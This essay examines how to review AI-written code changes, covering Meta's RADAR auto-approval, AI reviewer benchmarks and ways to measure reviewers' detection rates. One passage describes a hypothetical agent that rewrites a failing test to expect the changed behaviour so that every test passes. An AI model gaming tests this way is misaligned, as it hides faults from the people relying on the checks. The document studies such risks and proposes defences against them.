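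Discarding flaky tests can hide a real fault. For example, removing Java's `synchronized` keyword may cause failures only occasionally, so a test that exposes the fault will give inconsistent results. It is safer to run such a test many times on each version and compare how often it fails. No failures in 100 runs of the old version and eight in 100 runs of the new one would be good evidence that the edit caused the problem.

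Tests can also mislead if the author edits them in the same change as the code. Suppose the test that adds "extra" already exists when an agent simplifies `getTokenList()`. The test fails, and the agent rewrites it to expect an `UnsupportedOperationException`. Every test now passes, and the edit looks like routine maintenance. The remedy is to run the original tests on the new code. If a rename stops them from compiling, the team can use a script to apply the same rename to them without changing the expected results.

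Agents appear less likely than people to alter existing tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 114,134 merged Java pull requests and found that those with agent involvement had 24% to 30% lower odds of modifying tests than human ones of the same size. They were also less likely to delete tests and more likely to add them. But an agent that writes a test after making an edit may record whatever the new code does as the expected result, so a new test is useful evidence that behaviour stayed the same only if it also passes on the old version.

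Some added tests don't run the relevant code because they replace it with a mock, a stand-in that returns a prepared answer. If a test replaces the tokenizer with a mock that returns an ordinary `ArrayList`, adding an entry to that list will succeed even if the real `getTokenList()` is faulty. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that among commits to test files, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

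Asking a model for a new set of tests after each edit is also a poor way to compare versions. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) found that after an edit that preserved behaviour, models dropped an average of 10.9 of their earlier tests and wrote 11.8 new ones, which together ran less of the code. Two versions that each pass their own set of tests may still behave differently on an input that only one set contains.

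## Deciding which changes people should read

A team that splits, filters and tests its changes may still have more than people can read closely. It can skim every change, or let software approve some and save careful reading for the rest. Meta took the second approach with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which merges changes that look low-risk and sends the others to human reviewers.

### How RADAR sorts changes

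RADAR's checks depend on where a diff came from. Vetted deterministic codemods skip most of them. Many of the other automated diffs come from RACER, an AI tool that follows runbooks, which are prewritten instructions for jobs such as removing dead code. According to Adams and colleagues, RACER was merging about 3,000 diffs a week, and 59% of its changes needed no human revisions. To merge without a human reviewer, a RACER diff has to get through these stages:

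| Stage | What keeps the diff from merging automatically |
|---|---|
| Runbook's record over the last 60 days | Any production incident, too many reverts or human rejections, or too few merged diffs to judge |
| Fixed rules | The diff touches open-source code, code under financial-reporting controls, or code that needs extra reviewers |
| Diff Risk Score | The diff is not among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% for runbooks with a strong record |
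| AI reviewer | Any edit is of a risky kind, or the reviewer's confidence is below 8 out of 10 |
| Daily cap | The runbook has reached its limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 diffs |
| Delay before merging | A person objects |

The Diff Risk Score is a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a diff is to cause harm, mainly a production incident (a failure in the live service). Each organisation within Meta can set its own limit on the score. One has relaxed the limit for automated diffs so far that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer instead.

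The AI reviewer reads the code and classifies each edit by type. Safe types include formatting, added tests, dead code removal and refactoring that preserves behaviour, while risky types include large structural changes, apparent bugs and security weaknesses. Before it submits a diff, RACER also runs deterministic checks, such as building the code and running its tests.

The risk limit is stricter for diffs written by people, and by default only the safest 5% qualify. The author of a qualifying diff can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards, and a further check can remove the need for that review. Authors can still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

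Suppose a runbook for simplifying code makes the `getTokenList()` edit in a company's private library. The edit touches no protected code and, as a four-line simplification, would probably get a low risk score. It passes tests that compare only the list's contents. It will then be flagged only if the AI reviewer notices that callers now share the tokenizer's array. If the reviewer classifies the edit as a harmless refactoring, nobody has a particular reason to object during the delay. If nobody traces a failure to the edit, the runbook keeps its clean record and can go on merging similar edits.

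### Why fewer incidents don't prove better review

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them. The diffs it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other diffs and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. These differences are far too large to be chance, but they don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because Meta did not assign diffs to it at random. RADAR handles diffs that were already less likely to cause problems.

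An illustration in the paper shows how much selection alone can do. Adams and colleagues describe a risk score that flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. They offer this as an example of how such a score works, not as a measured result. Apply it to 10,000 diffs, 50 of which would cause an incident:

| Group | Diffs | Would cause an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
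| Not flagged | 9,000 | 20 | 0.22% |

The unflagged diffs have about one thirteenth the incident rate of the flagged ones before anyone reviews them. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and runbooks with a bad record, so selection might explain most or all of the fiftyfold difference. To measure RADAR's own effect, Meta could send a random half of the diffs that qualify for automatic approval to human reviewers.

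The rates also include every diff that RADAR reviewed, even the roughly 204,000 that it did not merge. A diff that never merges can't cause an incident. If none of those 204,000 merged by another route, and the comparison group contains only merged diffs, the rates per merged diff would be about 1.6 times higher. Reverts would then be roughly half as common among RADAR's diffs as among other diffs, and incidents about 1/31 as common. RADAR's diffs would still look safe, but the difference in reverts would be much less striking.

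Experts at Meta examined the incidents one by one. A footnote appears to say that human reviewers would not have caught any of them, but the paper doesn't explain how the experts decided this.

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a diff to closing it by "over 330%", which can't be literally true because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 3.3 or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of about 70% or 77%, but the paper doesn't give the times needed to check. They also report a 35% reduction in the median time that diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review. That figure is possible, although people probably review simple diffs faster too.

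Meta later relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, and RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31%. Adams and colleagues say safety did not get worse. However, they don't give the earlier approval rate or separate incident rates for the two periods, so other teams can't use the result to choose their own limit.

### Choosing a threshold

In the illustration, 40% of the diffs that cause incidents, 20 in all, fall outside the flagged group. If people read only the 1,000 flagged diffs, they will miss those 20.

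That may still be better than asking people to read everything. Suppose reviewers who skim all 10,000 diffs catch 30% of the 50 faulty ones, or 15. If they read only the flagged diffs and catch 60% of the 30 faulty ones, they find 18. Because only 60% of the faulty diffs are flagged, routing with this score helps only if reviewers' detection rate rises by more than two thirds (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67) when they have fewer diffs to read. In the jEdit experiment, reviewers were about twice as likely to find swapped arguments in a short change as in a long one. Nobody has shown that shortening the review queue has an equally large effect.

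A team could flag more diffs, but each would then get less attention. The right threshold also depends on how harmful the missed faults are. A score that predicts incidents may work well for a change that could bring down a website but badly for one that slowly corrupts data, because the model behind the score can learn only from failures that somebody noticed and traced to a change.

Diffs below the threshold still go through tests and AI review, so the risk of skipping human review depends largely on how well AI reviewers find faults.

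### How often AI reviewers catch bugs

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could take over code review completely. In a "lights-off" factory, AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. Their benchmark contains 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, and each pull request had a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. A human reviewer pointed out the bug before the code merged in half of the pull requests, and the bug was found after merging in the rest.

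The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, described the known bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those found later. The second figure is especially encouraging because the project's own reviewers and tests had missed those bugs. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

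Yang and colleagues also calculate that people and the AI together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, but this figure doesn't measure people working with AI. The benchmark was designed so that human reviewers had found every bug in one half and none in the other. The 82.1% combines all of the first half with the 64.2% of the second half that the AI caught.

The researchers estimated how detection varied with the type of change and the type of bug across ten models. They report odds ratios, which are hard to interpret directly, so the last column shows how each would change a 70% detection rate.

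| Difference | Odds ratio | 70% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Diff is one standard deviation longer, on a logarithmic scale | 0.591 | 58% |
| Diff contains more kinds of material, such as code, tests and configuration | 0.795 | 65% |
| Pull request fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.521 | 55% |
| Bug is not visible from the diff alone | 0.382 | 47% |
| Bug is less severe | 0.525 | 55% |
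| Bug affects usability instead of basic function | 0.454 | 51% |

These are associations, but they suggest that long diffs are harder for AI reviewers too, so a team can't expect good results from giving them the diffs that people find unreadable. The largest drop is for bugs that aren't visible from the diff. The `getTokenList()` edit would be one of these for any reviewer who doesn't already know how `Arrays.asList` behaves.

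AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 pull requests from two large company codebases than on open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the company code were visible from the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The company code also can't have been in the models' training data. A company that relies on the open-source figures would therefore probably overestimate how well an AI reviewer would do on its own code.

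Across six leading models, the AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but correctly described the bug in only 56.2%. They ran code in about 8% of their steps and spent most of the rest reading and searching. In a pull request to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because the description and a code comment both said it worked as intended. A confident label such as "renaming only" can evidently mislead an AI reviewer, much as it can a person.

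### Patches that look right but aren't

The benchmark measures how many known bugs AI reviewers find, but not how often they object to sound code. Every pull request in it contains a bug, and the researchers didn't check whether the reviewers' other comments were correct.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured both kinds of mistake. They chose 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the usual benchmark tests, but the researchers ultimately labelled 55 as wrong, nearly all because they failed a stricter set of tests. Three Claude 5.5 models, which could read the project and run their own tests, reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses a similar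 AI reviewer.

Depending on the model and effort, the reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones. The strongest combination, Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. If one in six incoming patches were wrong, 8.8% of the patches this reviewer accepted would be wrong. That is a useful improvement, but too small to justify approving patches on the reviewer's verdict alone.

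The results may understate how good the reviewers were. The stricter tests were based on the project's official fix, and some check behaviour that the original request never mentioned. A model compared the tests with the requests and judged that the request clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 patches. Opus accepted just one of those six at medium and high effort. Six patches are too few for a reliable rate, and nobody has checked the model's classification by hand.

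Shen and colleagues also found that the reviewers sometimes described a fault and approved the patch anyway. Of 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 identified the fault exposed by the stricter test, and 163 raised some specific concern about how the code worked. A routing system that uses only the verdict would discard these warnings. Sending every patch with such a concern to a person would have stopped those 163 mistaken approvals. People would also have received some correct patches, but the researchers didn't count how many.

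No study gives both detection and false-alarm rates across a full range of changes. The available results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models.

| Kind of change | AI reviewer | Problems caught | Sound changes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source changes with a bug found before merging | Claude Opus 5 | 80% | Not measured |
| Open-source changes with a bug found after merging | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | Not measured |
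| Django patches that passed the usual tests | Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 55% | 6% |
| Java commits that may change behaviour | GPT-5 | 92% | 18% |

The last row comes from the 183 commits that Ayub and colleagues labelled by hand. GPT-5 classified only whether each commit changed behaviour, not whether the change was a mistake.

### When similar models write and review the code

An AI reviewer adds less protection if it shares the author's misunderstandings. If a model writes `return Arrays.asList(tokens);` on the mistaken assumption that the method makes a copy, it may well repeat the mistake when it reviews the line. Starting the review in a fresh session doesn't correct the misunderstanding, because it only removes the earlier reasoning.

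The Django results suggest that models from one family tend to miss the same faults. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 and Haiku, a much smaller model, rejected 27 at high effort. Both models rejected 22 of the patches and both missed 21, compared with about 13 that both would have missed if their mistakes had been independent. Some of the overlap may be because certain patches were hard to judge or had questionable tests.

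The evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies helps. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) reports that a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. Nothing shows how typical those changes were, or how many of the bugs a second review by Claude would have found.

In a more controlled comparison, Yang and colleagues combined three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, and separately combined one review each from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The top five comments from the single-model set found slightly more bugs, catching 68.0% of those found before merging, against 66.8% for the mixed set, and 53.6% of those found later, against 52.8%. The benefit of combining reviews seems to have come from repeating the review rather than from using different models.

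That experiment doesn't settle the question for AI-written code, because the benchmark's pull requests go back to 2015 and people wrote many of them. A better test would have two models write changes and then review their own and each other's. For now, a differential test is a more promising second check than another model's opinion, because its result doesn't depend on any model's predictions about how `Arrays.asList` behaves.

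### How AI comments affect human reviewers

Many teams use AI reviewers to help human reviewers instead of replacing them. This can fail if the AI makes too many comments or draws attention to the wrong lines.

Early AI code review tools produced a lot of noise. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compared four popular tools with human reviewers in the same projects. Between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments led to code changes, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of human comments. AI comments about a specific block of code led to changes more often than those about a whole file. The tools mostly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so these figures are weak evidence about current products.

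Newer AI reviewers make better comments but can still produce too many. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, Opus 5 made about six comments per review. Suppose it did the same on 1,000 pull requests, 50 of which had a serious bug, and caught 72% of those bugs. Of its roughly 6,000 comments, 36 would describe a serious bug. Many of the others could be useful, and sound code might get fewer comments, but finding those 36 would be much like looking for four important lines in a 400-line diff.

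Ranking the comments helps, because 89% of the known bugs that the reviewers found across the models were in their first three comments. A team could hide the rest by default and miss few of those bugs. Asking for a more comprehensive review helped several models, but it led Opus 5 to make over 50% more comments without finding clearly more bugs in its top five.

Even accurate comments can distract people from more important problems. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews redirected their attention and led them to find a larger number of minor issues but not of severe ones. The developers also didn't save time or feel more confident. So we can't assume that an AI's detection rate adds to a person's. If the AI lists five small problems, a reviewer may check those five and never read the line with a serious bug.

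*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of similar behaviour in 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects. When an AI agent started the review or several agents took part, an agent usually posted a summary and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the change was merged. The reviewer may have read the code carefully, but the comment reads more like agreement with a summary than an independent check.

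These reviews were faster than human-only reviews in two of the three groups of projects, although the measure favours large changes. Zhong and colleagues divide review time by the number of changed lines, so a one-day review of 1,000 lines counts as ten times as efficient as a one-day review of 100. They also report more "review smells", or signs of a poor process, when AI took part. Most of the increase came from a rule that counts a smell whenever one reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that checks everything breaks that rule automatically, so the result doesn't show that more bugs got through.

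As a simple precaution, people could read high-risk changes before they see the AI's comments, then use the comments to look for anything they missed. This takes more time, and none of these studies tested it.

### Whether software should approve changes alone

Commercial products now let ordinary teams choose which changes people read. Pogorelec (2026) reported in November, in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, that Anthropic had launched a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, fix problems and approve changes according to a team's policy. The policy matters more here than the product because it determines which changes a person never sees.

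Published figures for such products are encouraging but incomplete. After Anthropic adopted its earlier Code Review tool, the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to InfoQ (2026). Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, according to a summary on daily.dev, but the false-alarm rate could be higher because engineers can ignore a bad comment without marking it. Neither figure shows how many bugs the tool missed.

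The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has gone further by letting some changes skip human approval. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes the team's aim as the least human review time "that doesn't raise reverts or incidents". Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. An AI reviewer checks every pull request, and a classifier then decides how much human approval each one needs, if any. According to paddo's summary, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

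A lower revert share is an improvement, but if the number of pull requests exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts would still have risen by 20%. The models may also have improved over the same months. Like every count of reverts, the figure leaves out faults nobody has found.

The process has also had problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and an AI reviewer that spent most of its effort on code the author hadn't changed.

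The best argument for removing human approval is that much of it may already involve little reading, as the many silent approvals at the company He and colleagues studied suggest. If software could replace a quick click by an overloaded colleague, requiring that click may add delay and a false sense of security. It also takes time that people could spend on a change to payments or permissions. An AI reviewer that finds 64% of the bugs that ordinary review misses is clearly worth having.

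But that doesn't justify removing people who do read the code. Human reviewers in the benchmark were better than AI at noticing maintainability problems, and they may know why a system works as it does even when no document explains it. Review also teaches people about the code. Adams and colleagues think RADAR's effect on this learning is acceptable for now, because the diffs it handles differ from those people usually review, but they warn that this may change as it handles more.

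Like a filter, an AI reviewer can repeat its mistakes. If it classifies a type of faulty simplification as safe, it could approve hundreds of them before anyone notices. RADAR's daily caps limit this damage, although a cap of 2,000 diffs is high.

Yang and colleagues conclude that present evidence supports lights-off operation only for narrow changes with minor consequences. That is sensible, but a change's size or label isn't enough to show that it qualifies. Automatic approval is easiest to defend when a failure would do little harm, be noticed quickly and be easy to reverse, and when the evidence for unchanged behaviour includes more than a model's assessment. That evidence could be an exact replay of a vetted rule, identical compiled code, or comparison tests that ran the changed lines.

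Other changes should go to someone who has time to read them, especially if they affect money, permissions, stored data or a promise to outside users. The `getTokenList()` edit would need a human reviewer, though it is small and its description sounds harmless, because it changes a public method and callers not covered by the company's tests may depend on what it returns. The reviewer should receive the documented promise of an "independent modifiable list" along with the four changed lines, since the diff alone gives little reason to question them.

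## Measuring what an approval is worth

Sending a risky change to someone with time to read it helps only if that person usually notices what is wrong. To estimate how many faulty changes its reviewers approve, a team needs to know how many they receive and the share they detect.

### From detection rate to remaining risk

Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and reviewers always approve sound changes. Out of 10,000 changes, 400 are faulty and 9,600 are sound. Reviewers who catch 76% of faults, as they did with swapped arguments in the short jEdit change, stop 304 faulty changes and approve the other 96. They approve 9,696 changes in total, so the chance that an approved change is faulty is 96 ÷ 9,696, or about 1.0%. If they catch only 36%, as in the long jEdit change, they approve 9,856 changes, 256 of them faulty, and the chance rises to about 2.6%.

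This is an application of Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence (here, the approval). If p is the share of changes that are faulty before review and d is the detection rate, then:

chance that an approved change is faulty = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Faulty before review | Faulty after approval, 76% detection | Faulty after approval, 36% detection |
|---|---|---|
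| 1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 4% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 6.6% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 13.8% |

The fault rate before review matters as much as the reviewer's detection rate. Reviewers who catch 76% of faults in code with a 10% fault rate leave the same risk as reviewers who catch 36% in code with a 4% fault rate. A team could therefore double its detection rate by shortening its diffs, then lose the whole benefit by adopting an agent that makes more mistakes.

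### Why activity figures don't measure detection

Most teams already track how often reviewers approve changes, how long they take and how many comments they write, but none of these figures gives the detection rate.

In the example with a 4% fault rate, the careful reviewers approve 97.0% of changes and the careless ones 98.6%. If the fault rate fell to 2%, the careful reviewers would approve 98.5%, almost the same as the careless reviewers did at the 4% fault rate.

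Review time depends on interruptions, the size of the change and how well its author explained it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) point out that a correct change can still be hard to review if it lacks a rationale or evidence of testing. They also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers checked the code more closely, or that they needed more explanation before they could start.

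Comment counts are also a poor measure of what an approval is worth, because a reviewer who writes twelve comments about style and misses a fault looks more diligent than one who writes a single comment that prevents an outage.

### Two reviewers, two decisions

Even a patch that was approved once may be rejected on a second review. The evaluation group METR asked four active maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know where any patch came from. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, contradicting the original decision about a third of the time. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

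Many of the disagreements over the merged patches were probably about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated these patches, on average, about 90% of the way to being ready to merge. The result therefore doesn't mean that a third of them were faulty. The conditions were also unusual, because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks, though METR told them that the patches had passed tests. Some maintainers may have recognised code from their own project, which would have made them more likely to accept it.

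Noisy decisions complicate the calculation above, which assumed that reviewers approve every sound change. If they caught 76% of faults but accepted only 68% of sound changes, about 1.4% of approved changes would be faulty instead of 1.0%.

A rejection doesn't prove that the reviewer found a fault. If 4% of changes are faulty, someone who rejects 32% of all changes at random will reject 32% of the faulty ones, and 4% of the changes they approve will still be faulty. A test of reviewers should therefore count a fault as found only if the reviewer identifies it.

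### Planting known faults

A team can measure how often its reviewers catch defects by deliberately planting some in the changes they review. Hospitals and airports have used the same method to test people who search for rare dangers.

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The 14 radiologists had consented in advance, and each read about eight test cases. The cases carried fictitious names, and a radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report on one learned that it was a test. Nobody reported recognising a test case before that.

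At airports, the Threat Image Projection system adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners who spot the picture learn immediately that it was a test, and that any screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard has to retrain.

A software team could run a similar exercise in five steps:

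1. Tell reviewers that the exercise exists, explain how the team will use the results, and get their agreement.
2. Have a coordinator add a realistic accidental fault to a copy of a genuine change and keep a private record of it.
3. Set the merge server to refuse that change no matter who approves it.
4. Reveal the fault as soon as the reviewer decides, then close the pull request so that nobody builds on it.
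5. Submit some sound changes in the same way, to measure false alarms.

Submitting the changes with planted defects from a coding agent's account avoids making a colleague look careless. The results should describe groups of changes, not individual reviewers, because each reviewer will see too few planted defects. A reviewer who finds six out of eight could have a true detection rate from about 35% to 97%.

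Even if a whole team misses none of 30 seeded faults of a certain kind, the result at 95% confidence rules out only miss rates above about 10%. Reviewers who miss 10% of such faults would still have a 4% chance of finding all 30 (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). In general, no misses in n seeds rules out miss rates above about 3 ÷ n at the same confidence level.

| What the team wants to establish | Seeds needed |
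|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 30, with no misses |
| Miss rate below 1% | 300, with no misses |
| A drop in detection from 76% to 36% | About 25 in each group |
| A drop in detection from 76% to 66% | About 320 in each group |

The last two rows give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A team that receives 2,000 changes a month and adds one seed for every 200 would have 30 seeds in three months. That is enough to notice that reviewers are failing badly on long diffs, but not to notice a gradual decline. With random assignment, the team could also run the direct test of noise that researchers have not yet done.

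The result applies only to faults like the ones the team planted. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows how much the choice of faults can matter, although it tested AI reviewers and used only five short Python functions in each experiment. Some of the planted bugs were textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error in page numbering. Others broke industry-specific rules, for instance by calculating an insurance premium over a fixed 365-day year. Across four models, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and how much industry knowledge the bug required.

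The best seeds probably come from a project's own history. A coordinator can take a fault the team has already repaired and put it back into a current change, much as the agent in the codemod example undid the repair to `getTokenList()`. But the history contains only faults that somebody eventually noticed, and experienced reviewers may remember them.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

An exercise full of faults can also make reviewers look better than they are, because people find things more easily when they expect to find them.

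| Task | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory search of images | 7% (target in 50% of images) | 30% (target in 1%) |
| Radiologists reading mammograms | 12% (cancer in 50% of cases) | 30% (cancer in about 1%) |
| Players of the game Airport Scanner | 8% (items appearing over 1% of the time) | 73% (items appearing under 0.15% of the time) |

The laboratory figures come from an experiment that *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites as the first on the subject. The game figures, reported in APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, come from about 200 million simulated bag searches.

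The mammogram result is the most relevant because the radiologists were doing their own job. After the nine months, six of them read the same 100 cases, half with cancer, in a single session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed during normal work, and at least one found each of the other eight. The laboratory setting may explain some of the improvement, but Evans and colleagues argue that people should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real.

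*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reports similar effects in newly trained airport screeners and in specialists reading cervical cancer tests. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because its task was easy.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. The average effect was very large, though small studies tended to report bigger effects, which could mean researchers left weaker results unpublished. The effect was stronger when people learned after every decision whether they were right.

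Code review differs from screening mammograms and baggage. A gun in an X-ray has a recognisable shape, whereas `return Arrays.asList(tokens);` is wrong only because it breaks the method's contract with its callers. Code reviewers also find many minor problems, which may keep them engaged, and they seldom learn whether an approval was correct, which may weaken the effect of rarity. But they too have to decide when to stop looking and how much suspicion justifies an objection. They probably also miss more faults when faults are rare, though the figures for mammograms and baggage can't show how many more.

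The effect would become more important as agents make fewer mistakes. Suppose the fault rate falls from 4% to 1%, and the share of faults that reviewers miss rises from 24% to 60%, the same 2.5-fold increase as the radiologists'. Out of 10,000 changes, reviewers would approve 60 faulty ones instead of 96. The merged code would be safer, but the same amount of reading would catch only 40 faults instead of 304. If the agents also produced 1.6 times as many changes, reviewers would again approve 96 faulty ones.

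Seeds might keep reviewers alert as well as measure them. Becker and colleagues found that adding test images with feedback helped students notice rare targets. But when students were looking for two letters and every test image contained the same one, they got no better at finding the other. A team that always plants arithmetic mistakes could see its reviewers' scores rise while they continue to miss methods that return shared data. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting such tests "does not improve sensitivity over double screening", in which two people read every case.

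### Estimating missed faults from two reviewers

If two people review the same changes separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many problems both missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose two reviewers independently read the same 200 changes. Ana finds 12 faults and Ben finds 9, including 6 that Ana also found, so together they find 15. Ben found half of the faults Ana found, which suggests that he finds about half of all faults. If his 9 are half the total, there are about 18 faults, including about 3 that neither reviewer found.

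The Chapman formula makes a small correction that helps when the numbers are low. Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each reviewer found, and m is the number both found:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

For Ana and Ben, this is 13 × 10 ÷ 7 − 1, or about 17.6. Ana's detection rate would be about 68%, Ben's 51%, and their combined rate 85%.

The estimate assumes that Ben is no more likely to find a fault that Ana found than one she missed. That is false if they discuss the changes or see each other's comments, and it can be false even if they work separately, because some faults are easier for everyone to find. Suppose the changes contain ten obvious faults and ten as subtle as the `getTokenList()` edit. If both reviewers find all the obvious faults and none of the subtle ones, then n₁, n₂ and m are all 10, and the formula gives a total of 10 faults when there are 20.

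Research on visual search suggests that two checks often miss the same thing. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people who saw the same display twice missed the same hard-to-see target both times almost twice as often as chance would predict. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI read the images first, and it missed 32 of the 45 cancers that the human readers then missed. A team that compares a person with an AI reviewer therefore can't assume that their mistakes are independent.

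The estimate improves with more reviewers, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four as the minimum for a suitable one. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compares versions of the method on documents with a known number of defects. It recommends a jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, the estimator multiplies the number of defects that only one reviewer found by (k − 1) ÷ k, where k is the number of reviewers, and adds the result to the number of different defects found. If four reviewers find 15 different defects, and only one reviewer found each of 6 of them, the estimate is 15 + 6 × ¾, or 19.5.

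Most teams can't have every change reviewed four separate times, but they could do this for a small random sample. They would need to combine the results from many changes, since most changes contain no fault. Reviewers' shared blind spots make the estimated total number of faults too low, so the resulting detection rate is best read as an upper limit.

### Tracing faults back to the approved diff

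Faults that reach users are also evidence about review. When one appears, the team can find the change that introduced it, for instance with `git bisect`, and open the approved diff. The team can then record the size and kind of the change, who or what approved it, whether the fault was visible in the diff, and how long the fault took to surface.

These records also set an upper limit on the detection rate. Suppose reviewers catch 30 faults in one quarter's changes, and another 20 from the same changes surface over the following year. The detection rate was at most 60% (30 of 50), and each further fault that surfaces will lower that limit. The fix for the `getTokenList()` fault came thirteen months after the release, so a team that stopped counting faults after a quarter could easily have recorded that change as sound.

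A count of traced faults, like the production incident rates at Meta, can't by itself measure how well people review. If most of the traced faults come from long diffs, that may be only because long diffs contain more code.

Hindsight also distorts the measurement, because a faulty line looks obvious to someone who already knows about the failure. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of the share of cancers missed at an earlier screening range from 10% to 35%, depending on whether the reviewer knew about the later diagnosis. Even reviewers who know the diagnosis don't count every late discovery as a mistake. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* cites a Norwegian review of 1,010 cancers that appeared between screenings, in which radiologists judged that the earlier reading had missed 246 (24%).

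A fairer check is to mix the old diff with correct changes and give them all to several reviewers who don't know its history. If most of them find the fault, the original reviewer probably needed more time or a shorter diff. If none of them do, more careful reading is unlikely to help, and the team should add a test or document the method's guarantees.

### Measures by size and kind of change

A single detection rate for all changes would hide the differences that matter most. Four measures are enough to start with, provided the team calculates each one separately for short and long changes, and for mechanical and behaviour changes:

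- the share of seeded faults that reviewers identified
- the share of sound test changes in which reviewers reported a fault that wasn't there
- the share of ordinary changes in which reviewers found a real fault
- the number of faults later traced back to every 1,000 approved changes, and how long they took to surface

Seeds and ordinary reviews together also give an estimate of the starting rate for the Bayes calculation. If reviewers find a fault in 3% of changes and catch 60% of seeds, about 5% of changes were faulty (3% ÷ 0.6). This works only if the seeds are about as hard to find as real faults. The results might look like this invented example:

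| Kind of change | Real faults found | Seeds found | Estimated fault rate before review | Estimated fault rate after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short behaviour change | 4.8% of changes | 24 of 30 | 6% | 1.3% |
| Long behaviour change | 5.0% | 15 of 30 | 10% | 5.3% |
| Short mechanical change | 0.8% | 24 of 30 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Long mechanical change | 0.9% | 9 of 30 | 3% | 2.1% |

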